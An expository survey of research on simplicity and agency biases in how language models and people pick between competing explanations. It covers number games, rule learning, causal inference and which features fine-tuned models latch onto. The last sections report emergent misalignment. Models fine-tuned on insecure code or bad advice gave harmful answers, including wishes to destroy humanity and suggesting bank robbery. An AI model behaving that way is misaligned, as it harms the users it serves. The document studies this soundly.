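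This evidence can conflict with a preference for short descriptions. "Even numbers" is one word shorter than "powers of 2". In Python, `x%2==0` takes 48 bits and `x&x-1==0`, a test for powers of 2 that compares binary digits, takes 64. A prior based on these programs would favor even numbers by 16 bits. Each example that is a power of 2 reduces that advantage by about 2.8 bits, so powers of 2 would become more probable only after six examples. People who switch after three give the coincidence more weight than they would under this prior.

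Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, on the number game. They used 146 sets of up to four numbers, with each set fitting at least two rules, and compared the models with people who had played the same game. They also made a version with cities. For example, Austin, Dallas and Houston are all in the United States, but they are also all in Texas, which suggests a narrower rule.

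With a plain prompt, the models showed no strong sign of noticing the coincidences. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" to 85 percent of the questions about numbers, compared with 24 percent for people. These answers are poor evidence of a simplicity bias. The model may have been applying the rule "any number up to 100", which is extremely simple by every measure, but a general habit of answering "yes" would produce the same pattern.

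The researchers then added facts to the prompt, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. With these facts, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's in the number game. GPT-4o had answered correctly about nearly all of these facts when the researchers asked about them directly, so the plain prompt must not have led it to use them. Showing GPT-4o two worked examples with reasoning had a similar effect. The results for the smaller models were mixed.

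This suggests that part of the difficulty was thinking of the candidate rules, rather than judging between them. The added facts named the rules that the researchers used for scoring, so the model no longer had to come up with "power of 2". These models are fairly old, and a newer model that reasons before it answers might list the candidates without help.

### The rules GPT-4 wrote down

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had GPT-4 label new cases and write out its rule. They adapted an experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues in which people learned invented adjectives such as "wudsy" from sets of one to five coloured shapes. A shape might be wudsy if it was blue or small. The models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" and received the correct labels after each set. Each of the 112 rules had about 75 objects to label.

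Of these rules, 34 needed only operators such as "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 also needed quantifiers, such as "all", "some" and "the only", which let a rule refer to other objects in the set. On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 labelled 98.7 percent correctly under the rules without quantifiers, and people labelled 93.2 percent correctly. Under the rules with quantifiers, GPT-4 labelled 73.7 percent correctly and people 79.2 percent.

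In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule after each set. Loo and colleagues compared these rules with those of a Bayesian model that builds formulas from a fixed list of logical operators and favours short formulas. The table shows some of the final rules from both models, with the share of the known labels that each rule got right.

| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Labels right | Bayesian model's rule | Labels right |
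|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle or blue | blue, or a yellow or green circle | 100% | circle or blue | 100% |
| small and blue | small blue circle, rectangle or triangle | 100% | small and blue | 100% |
| blue or small | small triangle or rectangle | 70% | blue or small | 100% |
| same colour as all other objects of the same shape | blue, or a triangle, or a green circle, or a yellow rectangle | 58% | no object has the same shape but a different colour | 100% |

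In the first row, GPT-4's rule is equivalent to the true one, but it mentions four features instead of two and uses seven words instead of three. A direct translation into code would also be longer. Neither a preference for short sentences nor a preference for short programs can explain this wording.

GPT-4 seemed instead to string together the features of objects already known to be wudsy. Such a rule may be easy to write even though it is long, since each added phrase repeats words from the prompt and could have low surprisal. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

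For the rules without quantifiers, GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the true one 44.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for the Bayesian model. For the rules with quantifiers, GPT-4 never found an equivalent rule, while the Bayesian model found one 22.7 percent of the time. None of GPT-4's final rules used a quantifier. Loo and colleagues suggest that learners may not expect an object's label to depend on the objects around it, and that GPT-4 might have used quantifiers if the prompt had mentioned them.

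The Bayesian model's operators also gave it an advantage. One true rule was "circle or blue, but not both", which the model could express briefly and exactly using its "if and only if" operator. GPT-4 proposed "a large green or medium yellow circle", which got 71 percent of the labels right.

Loo and colleagues found that a language model can reason more like a person than the Bayesian model does. They adjusted about 2 percent of the parameters of Gemma-7B, a small open model, to match people's answers, then tested it on new lists of objects. It explained 84.8 percent of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian model did, and tended to make the same mistakes as people at the same points. A version trained on the correct labels instead explained only 57.6 percent, so the close match didn't come just from learning the rules.

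The match held for 20 rules that the researchers left out of training, although these reused operators from the training rules. It largely failed to extend to a new kind of rule about which colour was in the majority. Because the researchers had fitted Gemma to people's answers, the result shows that such a model can imitate human learning closely, but not that it does so without this fitting.

Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also patch together long rules, as GPT-4 did, and have no strong preference for short ones. This is compatible with Feldman's result, because he measured how hard a rule was for people to learn, not which formula they had in mind. Piantadosi and colleagues asked people to describe their rules, but the descriptions were mostly too vague to use.

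### Explaining everything in as few steps as possible

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested models newer than GPT-4 on invented worlds instead of familiar coloured shapes. Their benchmark, INABHYD, describes families of creatures with names such as "dalpist" and "rompus", arranged in a tree of types and subtypes. A program writes each question, hiding some of the facts and giving observations that those facts would explain. The model has to propose hypotheses that account for all the observations.

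In one small example, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy. A model could also explain the same observations with three hypotheses, namely that rompuses are rainy, that sarpers are rainy and that Jerry is rainy.

Sun and Saparov give an answer credit for weak accuracy if it explains all the observations, and for strong accuracy only if it exactly matches the simplest explanation. They also calculate a quality score, which rewards hypotheses that do a lot of explaining:

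quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer)

A "use" is one appearance in the proofs of the observations, and an answer that fails to explain them all scores 0. Sun and Saparov illustrate the score with real animals:

| Hypothesis | Uses in the simplest answer | Uses in a longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 | 3 |
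| All rodents are mammals | 3 | – |
| All rats are mammals | – | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | – | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | – | 1 |
| Average | 9/3 = 3 | 10/5 = 2 |

The longer answer has a quality of 2/3. In the dalpist example, each of the three separate hypotheses is used once and the single hypothesis is used three times, so the quality is 1/3.

As a check on the score, three people with graduate degrees chose the best of three explanations for each of 100 questions, looking for one that was both adequate and concise. The score agreed with the majority's choice 79 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a rule based on length and an expected 33 percent for random choice. Even among simple statements about invented animals, length is a rather poor guide to which explanation people find best.

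All seven models had weak and strong accuracy above 80 percent when the tree had one level and the program hid a single fact. They did much worse with several hidden facts. When the tree grew from one level to two, the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80 percent to below 50, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, every model still explained all the observations at least 20 percent of the time but almost never found the simplest explanation.

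OpenAI's reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better. On the shallower trees they often explained the observations almost perfectly, but their strong accuracy was still notably lower and fell faster as the trees got deeper. Eight worked examples from trees of the same height helped the models on the deeper trees, while examples from one-level trees made little difference. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar questions raised its strong accuracy by 11 percentage points on one-level trees but only 1.5 points on four-level trees.

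The most common error was to add unnecessary hypotheses. One answer included both "every gomper is rainy" and "every dropant is rainy", although the second follows from the first and the given fact that dropants are gompers. Models also reversed relationships (for example, "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals"), repeated an observation as its own explanation, or mentioned creatures that weren't in the question.

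A model can make some of these errors even if it judges correctly which hypothesis is probable. For example, if every gomper is rainy and every dropant is a gomper, then every dropant must be rainy. Adding that last claim makes the answer longer but no less probable, yet it still counts against strong accuracy. In their sample prompts, Sun and Saparov asked for hypotheses that explain all the observations but didn't ask for as few as possible. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much the models wrote rather than what they inferred.

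Splitting a general rule into narrower ones raises a different problem, Popper's objection again. If all rodents are mammals, then all rats and all squirrels are too, so the two narrower claims together can't be less probable than the general one. Sun and Saparov's defence of their score assumes a prior that favours theories with fewer basic assumptions, which is reasonable if the theories are competing accounts of where the facts came from. If each basic rule had a prior probability of 1/10 and the rules were independent, one general rule would have a probability of 1/10 and two separate rules together would have a probability of 1/100.

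INABHYD removes one source of confusion, because the models have no reason to find dalpists more familiar than rompuses. But "dalpists are rainy" is shorter in words than the three separate statements, and would also be shorter as a program. A model that gives the longer answer misses the simplest hypothesis by both measures, so we can't tell from the benchmark which measure a model follows.

### Does a model follow the rule it states?

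A model's stated rules are useful evidence about its simplicity bias only if they match the rules behind its answers. Loo and colleagues checked this by turning GPT-4's stated rules into Python code and comparing the code's labels with GPT-4's own. For rules without quantifiers, the two sets of labels matched on 96.3 percent of the objects. The researchers take this as evidence that the stated rules and the labels come from a shared representation.

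However, GPT-4 wrote each rule before it labelled the objects, so it could have used the written rule as an instruction. The rule and the labels would then agree even if GPT-4 normally labels objects in some other way. Its accuracy supports this explanation. When GPT-4 had to state a rule, its score on the last quarter of the objects fell from 98.7 to 93.4 percent for the rules without quantifiers, and from 73.7 to 68.7 percent for the rules with them. If it had already been using the same rules, writing them down shouldn't have made it less accurate. The researchers ran each test only once, so the evidence is limited, but the drop appeared in both groups of rules.

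Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, collected models' predictions and descriptions separately. They gave each model a few points from an unknown curve and asked for the curve's height at other positions, one position per prompt. Although the model couldn't see its other answers, its predictions together often formed a smooth shape, such as a rising straight line. In another prompt, they showed the model the same points and had it choose a label for the pattern, such as "linear increasing", "bell shaped" or "unclear".

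Sometimes the label matched the predictions. In other trials, the model chose "unclear" even though the predictions rose in nearly a straight line, and in one it chose "linear decreasing" for a rising pattern. Lei and Cooper suggest that a model can predict a single height by continuing a local pattern, but must combine all the points into one description to name the shape.

"Unclear" may be a sensible answer, because many curves fit a few points and a straight line may be only the model's best guess. But this doesn't justify the label "linear decreasing". Lei and Cooper show selected trials and give no overall error rate, so we don't know how often such mismatches happen. They also had the models answer without writing out any reasoning, and writing it out might have improved the descriptions.

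The predictions depended on how the researchers asked for them. When a model gave all the heights in one reply, its curves were internally consistent but fit the points it had seen less closely. A model may not follow the same rule under every form of questioning, so a claim about its simplicity bias should specify how the researchers obtained the answers.

In both studies, a model's answers could follow a better or simpler pattern than the rule it stated. A long or clumsy statement is therefore weak evidence that the model prefers complicated hypotheses. Loo and colleagues also point to earlier work in which models plausibly explained whatever answer they had been instructed to choose, so a short, elegant statement isn't conclusive either.

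A follow-up question in INABHYD could test whether a model's predictions match the rules it states. Suppose a model has explained the rainy creatures by writing that rompuses are rainy, that sarpers are rainy and that Jerry is rainy. The researcher could then ask how likely a gergit, the third kind of dalpist, is to be rainy. Those three rules don't imply anything about gergits, while "dalpists are rainy" implies that the gergit is rainy. If the model is nearly certain that it is, its prediction fits the simpler rule, even though it wrote the longer explanation.

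## Do models share people's preference for single causes, minds and purposes?

Thor was a useful example because he has a mind and is a single cause that can account for almost anything. Rules about coloured shapes and rainy creatures lack both features. Language models could have learned to prefer explanations like Thor from human text, but only if people prefer them too. Psychologists have tested people for this preference much more thoroughly than anyone has tested models.

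### One illness or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When students knew nothing else, 96 percent blamed Tritchet's syndrome alone.

That choice is reasonable, because if all three illnesses are equally rare and independent, having one is more probable than having two. To find out whether people favour a single cause more than the probabilities justify, Lombrozo told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each illness. In one version, 50 aliens had the illness that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two. About 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens would have both of the other illnesses, so having those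 two was twice as probable as having the single illness. Two-thirds of the students still chose the single illness.

In another experiment, 108 students watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading the numbers. The table shows how many students chose the single illness in the versions that both experiments used.

| Probability of one illness compared with two | Read the numbers | Watched the slides |
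|---|---|---|
| 15 times as probable | 94% | 96% |
| Nine-tenths as probable | 89% | 59% |
| Half as probable | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as probable | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo fitted a curve to the answers of the students who read the numbers. As a group, they adjusted to the numbers about as much as Bayes' rule requires, but they started with a prior of 79 percent for the single illness, which favours it by a factor of about four, or about 2 bits. On the fitted curve, half the students choose the two illnesses when having both is about five times as probable as having the single one. The students who watched the slides had a weaker prior, at 68 percent.

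Choosing the single illness also seems to have distorted what students remembered. In the slide version where two illnesses were twice as probable, students who chose the single illness estimated that 19 percent of aliens had it. The other students estimated 8 percent, and the true figure was 7 percent.

The preference nearly disappeared when Lombrozo told students how many aliens had each pair of illnesses. In a version where two illnesses were one and a half times as probable as one, 61 percent of students chose the single illness without this information, and 17 percent did with it. So people may favour single causes partly because they underestimate how often two things occur together, rather than because they think the world is simple.

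The experiment can't show whether people judge simplicity by words or by programs, because both measures favor the single illness. "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" takes four words and "Treda has Morad's disease and a Humel infection" takes eight, and a program that lists one illness is also shorter than one that lists two. Counting causes, like counting words, ignores how complex each cause is. "Thor did it" cites only one cause, even though a program would need a lot of code to describe a thunder god.

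### When people prefer the complicated explanation

People also favor less flexible explanations when no words are involved. In an online experiment, 202 people saw ten seeds and judged which of two flower beds they came from. When one bed was a single point and the other was a line, people often chose the point even though the seeds lay slightly closer to the line. The point is the less flexible hypothesis, so some preference for it is correct under Bayes' rule, but people's preference was more than four times as strong as the rule implies.

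People's preference for a single cause can weaken or reverse, depending on how causes and effects are connected. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They favoured the simple one most strongly when two separate effects could be explained by either one cause or two, as in the Treda example. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed under another causal arrangement.

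In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) had 123 online participants and five experts rate a computer system's explanations of its conclusions about ships and weather. People tended to prefer the more complex versions but wanted the system to leave out low-level logical steps. Blom and colleagues also describe a proposal by Johnson and others that could reconcile these results. People may treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation has a high prior probability, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well, since several causes can produce each detail in more ways. So a model that had learned human habits perfectly would not always choose the single cause.

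Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, doubts that people care about simplicity at all. He argues that they prefer a simpler hypothesis only when it is also easier to process. People notice that a figure is symmetric more easily than that it consists of the same shape twice, even though the symmetric figure takes a mirror reversal as well as copying and moving. Adults also fail to learn the pattern "noun, noun, verb" from examples, but they can learn the same pattern with categories of meaning, such as animals and clothes. Complexity can't explain this difference, because the pattern is equally complex in both cases.

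Ease of processing could count as another kind of program length if we treat the human mind as an unusual machine on which mirror reversal is a short instruction. This risks the circularity that Sterkenburg warned about. Endress wants researchers to build their measures from the operations that learners actually have, which avoids the problem if they identify those operations independently.

If he is right, people's preferences are weak evidence of what a language model would find simple by its own processing. Operations that are easy for a transformer may not be easy for a person. A model could still learn from text which explanations people choose, without having the mental limits that led people to choose them.

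### Minds and purposes

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts that viewers asked to describe the film gave the shapes intentions, emotions and personalities. They saw a story with a chase, a fight and an escape.

People see purposes in nature too. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen reported in 1999 that younger schoolchildren, asked why some rocks are pointy, tended to prefer answers about what the points were for, such as keeping animals from sitting on them, while adults preferred an answer about how the rocks formed. But in 2009 Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset reported that adults accepted more false explanations based on purpose when they had to answer quickly. Education may therefore teach people to override the habit without removing it.

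*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several theories of why people do this. Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, argues that people detect agents too readily because false alarms do little harm. Suppose that running from a rustling bush does 1 unit of harm, and staying near a hidden predator does 1,000. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. Someone who runs may still believe it was almost certainly the wind, so running doesn't by itself show that they overestimate the danger.

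In the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's theory, as Freire and colleagues summarise it, anthropomorphic ideas are easy to remember and pass on because they let people explain something unfamiliar through beliefs, desires and feelings they already understand. Small differences in how readily people pass on ideas add up. Suppose equally many people start telling two stories about what causes storms, one about an angry god and one about air pressure, and each listener retells the first with a probability of 90 percent and the second with a probability of 60 percent. After ten retellings, the story about the god would be (0.9/0.6)^10, or about 58, times as common, without anyone having learned more about storms.

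Boyer's account gives the clearest reason to worry about language models. Text that people kept because it was memorable would contain more gods and spirits than the evidence supports. A model trained on it could learn to mention them often without learning to treat them as probable.

### What a test has to measure

Suppose we show a model Heider and Simmel's film and it writes that the large triangle is angry. It may have written this because the prompt encouraged storytelling, because people usually describe such films this way, or because it gives too much probability to the hypothesis that something with a mind caused the movement. Only the third explanation would be a bias toward minds, and we can't tell from the model's sentence which explanation is right.

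The same ambiguity affects the human results. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) calls it clearly implausible that Heider and Simmel's viewers believed the shapes had minds. They were more probably treating the film as fiction. *Shapeception* (2023) describes a stricter procedure, in which 339 people watched similar clips and chose between "mental interaction", "random movement" and "not sure". These participants gave a judgement instead of a story, but they were still judging how the shapes appeared to behave.

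Few studies have tested language models directly for these preferences. No published study seems to have given models Kelemen's questions about nature and compared their answers with a correct standard, or to have repeated Lombrozo's experiment on them with varying numbers. The closest tests use moving triangles and puzzles with several possible causes.

### Nine models watch the triangles

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on twelve animations of two triangles. Each model received each animation as 16 numbered stills and described what happened, in response to a prompt with no words about mental states. Three other language models then scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it ascribed to the triangles.

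| What the triangles do | Models' average score |
|---|---|
| One persuades, mocks or tricks the other | 2.31 |
| One chases or follows the other | 1.97 |
| They drift independently | 0.92 |

Adults in an earlier experiment averaged 4.3 on the clips with persuasion and trickery. All nine models scored lower, from 1.00 for Grok 4.3 to 3.08 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a neutral prompt, the models attributed minds to the triangles less than people did. This is evidence against the idea that models describe everything in human terms, but it is weakened because the adults had watched moving film and human raters had scored their descriptions.

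The models may not have followed the movement closely either. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the stills for four of the models, the average score for persuasion and trickery fell only from 2.65 to 2.56. When they showed these models only one still from each clip, the score for drifting triangles rose from 0.98 to 1.48. The models may therefore attribute slightly more intention when they have less information, although each model described each clip only once in these extra tests.

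Even a high score wouldn't have shown that a model overestimates the probability of minds. The animator meant one triangle to coax the other, so a description that mentions coaxing matches the script. The drifting triangles are a better test because nobody designed them to look as if they had intentions, and the models attributed little intention to them.

### Any cause or all of them

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested how people and models work out what causes a result. The player has four objects and a machine that switches on when the right ones, called nexioms, are on it. Under one rule, any nexiom is enough, while under the other, all the nexioms must be on the machine together. The player tests as many combinations as they like, then names the nexioms and the rule. The table shows how often players got both right, with 51 people and 24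 games per model under each rule.

| Player | Any nexiom is enough | All nexioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

People and all six models did better when one cause was enough. *How Can We Help Them Think Like Scientists?* (GX-Chen et al., 2025) had already reported this pattern in language models with a similar machine. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that the pattern resembles adults' bias, whereas young children explore both kinds of rule more evenly. GPT-5 did almost as well when one cause was not enough, so newer models may not show this difference at all.

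Neither verbal length nor program length predicts a preference for the "any" rule over the "all" rule. "Any nexiom" and "all nexioms" have two words each, and the matching Python functions, `any` and `all`, have three letters each. Something else must explain the preference, such as experience of a world in which one cause is usually enough.

But the pattern could also arise without any preference. A player starts with 32 hypotheses, since each of the 16 possible sets of nexioms can go with either rule. If a single object switches the machine on, 9 of them remain. When the machine needs two nexioms together, a single object never switches it on, which leaves 23. A player with no initial preference therefore needs more tests to identify an "all" rule, and one who stops early will get that rule wrong more often. In the games they won under the "all" rule, people ran an average of 11.2 tests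 and o4-mini ran 7.5.

The way people receive evidence also affects their accuracy. Under the "all" rule, 69 percent of people who ran their own tests identified the nexioms, compared with 45 percent of people who watched someone else's tests. A fairer test of a model's prior would give the model a fixed set of results that fit both rules and ask for the odds of one rule against the other.

A model that calculates probabilities correctly can also seem to prefer a single cause. Suppose a lawn gets wet only from rain or a sprinkler, and each occurs on one day in ten, independently. If the lawn is wet, the probability of rain is 0.1/0.19, or 53 percent. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain returns to 10 percent, because the sprinkler already explains the wet lawn. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on problems of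 this form. Most models discounted the second cause strongly, while people discounted it only weakly, apparently because they allowed for unmentioned causes.

Models sometimes favour a causal hypothesis more than the evidence warrants. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) tested three models on data in which a supposed cause made no difference to the outcome. The models often inferred a causal link anyway, about as readily when the variables had invented names. The experiment wasn't about agents, but unlike the triangle experiment, it had a correct answer to compare with the models' judgements.

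### When an agent is the right answer

Agents cause many events. If a sandwich disappears from an office fridge, a colleague probably took it, and a learner that gave people no special weight would often explain such events wrongly. A high prior for agents is a bias only if it exceeds the share of events that agents cause in the given setting.

Treating something as an agent can also be useful when it has no mind. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play a worker who decides each day whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices. When GPT-4.1 had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points, about as high as people's. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4 even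 though its predictions were worse than chance, so more accurate prediction can't be the whole reason for the gains.

A variation on Lombrozo's experiment could measure whether a model gives agents too much weight. A researcher would tell the model that people in a building have heard 1,000 knocks at night, all sounding alike, and that hot pipes caused 900 and visitors caused 100. The researcher would then ask how probable it is that a camera would have shown a visitor at the latest knock. The correct answer is 10 percent. An answer of 30 percent would favour the visitor by a factor of about four in odds, or 2 bits, as much as Lombrozo's students favoured a single illness.

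An answer of 30 percent could also come from a model that pulls every probability towards the middle. Swapping the numbers, so that visitors caused 900 of the knocks, would distinguish the two explanations. A model that only pulls probabilities towards the middle would then give about 70 percent, while one that favours agents by a factor of four would give about 97 percent. Replacing the visitor with a delivery robot that has no feelings or wishes would show whether the effect depends on the visitor having a mind.

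## When training examples fit two rules, which one does a model follow?

The test proposed earlier with odd and prime numbers uses a prompt whose examples fit two rules equally well. Researchers can also train a model on such examples, then test it on cases where the two rules give different answers.

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* used this method with a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. For example, a counting rule could accept any string with equally many opening and closing brackets, while a hierarchical rule would also require them to nest properly. Both rules accept "(())", but only the counting rule accepts "))((". LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers learned different rules depending on the training settings and the random seed, so a single trained transformer is weak evidence of which rule transformers generally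 learn.

### Two kinds of arithmetic

Researchers used the same method to find out what "simplest" means for a small network that has to choose between two algebraic structures. In one experiment, each input was equivalent to a number from 0 to 47 and a switch that is on or off. The network had to combine two such inputs. Under the plain rule, it adds the numbers, starting again from 0 after 47. Under the twisted rule, it multiplies the second number by 25 before adding if the first switch is on. Both rules combine the switches the same way.

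In arithmetic modulo 48, multiplying an even number by 25 leaves it unchanged (25 × 2 is 50, which becomes 2). The rules therefore disagree only when the first switch is on and the second number is odd, which is a quarter of all cases. The researchers trained networks on the other three quarters, and the plain rule was the only one that any network learned in full. That rule is shorter both in words and as a program. In Python, its number part is `(a+b)%48` (64 bits), while the other rule's is `(a+b*25**s)%48` (112 bits), where s is 1 if the first switch is on.

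Another pair of rules is harder to rank. The first rule combines any two of the 24 rearrangements of four objects by doing one after the other. The second uses only the 12 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, but pairs each with a separate switch that is on or off, which also makes 24 combinations. Of 10,000 networks trained on the cases where the rules agree, 93 percent learned neither, about 6.5 percent learned the first, and 0.5 percent learned the second, a ratio of 13 to 1 in favor of the first, or 3.7 bits.

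Which rule has the shorter program depends on how the program stores its inputs. "Rearrange four objects" is the shorter phrase, but if a program stores each input as an even rearrangement and a switch, the rule with the switch is easy to write, because the program can combine the two parts separately. The rule for all rearrangements then needs an extra step, like the multiplication by 25. The network started with no such storage scheme, because each input reached it as an arbitrary label.

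The researchers therefore measured the trained networks instead. Networks that learned the favoured rule tended to have a lower training loss, smaller weights and a lower learning coefficient, meaning their weights could be set less precisely. By these measures, the networks did favour the simpler solution. However, the learning coefficient and the training loss were so closely correlated that the researchers couldn't tell which mattered. Many networks that learned neither rule also had low values, and no property of the rules always predicted which one the networks learned.

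### Which feature of a text wins?

Those networks had been trained only on algebra, but a 2026 experiment tested a similar choice in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model already trained on a large amount of text. The researcher fine-tuned the model (continued its training on a smaller set of examples) to label passages X or Y. Every X passage was computer code with Spanish text, and every Y passage was English prose, so the model could learn to tell Spanish from English or code from prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it mostly labeled the passages by language.

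The researcher ran such contests between 37 features of text, in 663 pairs. A rating system like the one used in chess described the results well. It gives each feature a single number for its strength, and the difference between two features' strengths predicts how firmly the model will follow the stronger one. Ratings calculated without a particular pair still predicted that pair's winner 92.4 percent of the time.

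Language and leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with digits, as in "l33t") were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest. Two of the features happen to separate verbal length from program length, though the experiment wasn't designed to do so.

| Rule | Verbal length | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| "The text is in leetspeak" | 5 words | 96 bits, for `'e' not in t` |
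| "The text contains a lie" | 5 words | enormous, since it needs facts about the world |

The short program works because leetspeak turns every "e" into a "3", and an ordinary English passage almost always contains an "e". The leetspeak rule was far stronger than the rule about lies, as we would expect if models prefer short programs. If they preferred familiar wording, we would expect the opposite, because the two rules have the same number of words and "lie" is much more common than "leetspeak".

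This is suggestive, but the result could also arise because leetspeak changes nearly every word, while a passage may contain only one lie. The researcher partly tested this by making the losing feature more intense, such as by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie. Across the features tested, this shifted the odds by about 5 bits on average, enough to reverse many close contests but not the lopsided ones. Also, the program for detecting lies is enormous only for a computer that starts with no knowledge. A language model already stores many facts, and in a model with 27 billion parameters, lying and the other weak features connected with safety became stronger.

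Strength doesn't explain every choice. When confident, happy passages had one label and hesitant, sad ones had the other, the model learned to detect mood. When the researcher paired confidence with sadness instead, it learned to detect confidence. When the two features were closely matched, about 40 percent of the fine-tuned models learned neither and gave nearly every passage the same label.

Naming a feature in the prompt also changed which rule the model followed. The original prompt didn't define X and Y. When the prompt included an instruction to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained, for instance, fine-tuning usually moved the model towards that feature. The instruction removes the need to work out which feature matters, though it doesn't make figures easier to detect. If all 37 features were equally likely, naming one would provide about 5 bits of information.

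Naming had little effect on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity without changing its weights. For a probe, a feature's strength depended almost entirely on how much it changed that activity. Fine-tuning and probing also ranked the features somewhat differently, so a feature that is easy to learn by one method may be harder to learn by another, even in the same model. AI tools did most of the work. The researcher was about 80 percent confident in the overall picture but thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong.

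### From bad code to bad character

In the best-known example of ambiguous training data, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. None of the answers mentioned the security flaws. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the user". To see which rule the models had learned, the researchers asked them eight open-ended questions unrelated to code.

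Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that about 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers in this experiment were misaligned, compared with about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. Some of the misaligned answers were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the models learned from secure code, or from insecure code presented as educational. The educational case is especially informative because the code fits the narrow rule but gives no reason to think its writer is malicious.

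The effect extends beyond code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. The effect also occurred in reasoning models that received only a score for each answer, with no bad answers to copy. The researchers took this as a sign that the broad behaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

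Models can also generalise broadly from politically slanted answers. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers to economics questions. Its answers about crime, the environment and cultural taste moved in the same political direction. 200 dry economics questions were enough to produce such a shift.

In all these cases, the broad rule is shorter in words. "Give harmful answers" has three words, while "Give harmful answers about cars and good answers about everything else" has eleven. The broad rule is probably also shorter as a program, because both programs would need the same enormous part that recognises harm, but the narrow one would also have to check the subject. So we can't tell from the basic result which kind of length matters.

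Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that models learn the broad solution because it gives a lower training loss than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for exceptions by training one model on one dataset with 29 schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. No schedule produced a similar or lower training loss while also improving behaviour on other subjects. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' explanation but doesn't establish why the broad solution is easier to reach.

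### Is the broad trait just a familiar idea?

One possible reason is that villains are common in human text, so "villain" is a short, familiar label that covers all the bad advice. If the label were the whole explanation, traits with equally short and familiar names should spread about equally far, and each trait should spread equally far no matter how the model is trained.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against both predictions. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly in words, and studied two, "unsafe" and "sycophantic". After training on one subject, models were about as sycophantic on other subjects as on that one. Unsafe advice generally spread less.

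How far unsafe advice spread also depended on which of the network's layers the researchers trained. On a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent, each one-unit rise in the rate of unsafe answers about medicine, the training subject, came with a rise of 0.63 units for do-it-yourself questions when they trained only the first three layers, and 0.37 units when they trained only the last three. The trait has the same name in both cases, so the name's length and familiarity can't explain the difference.

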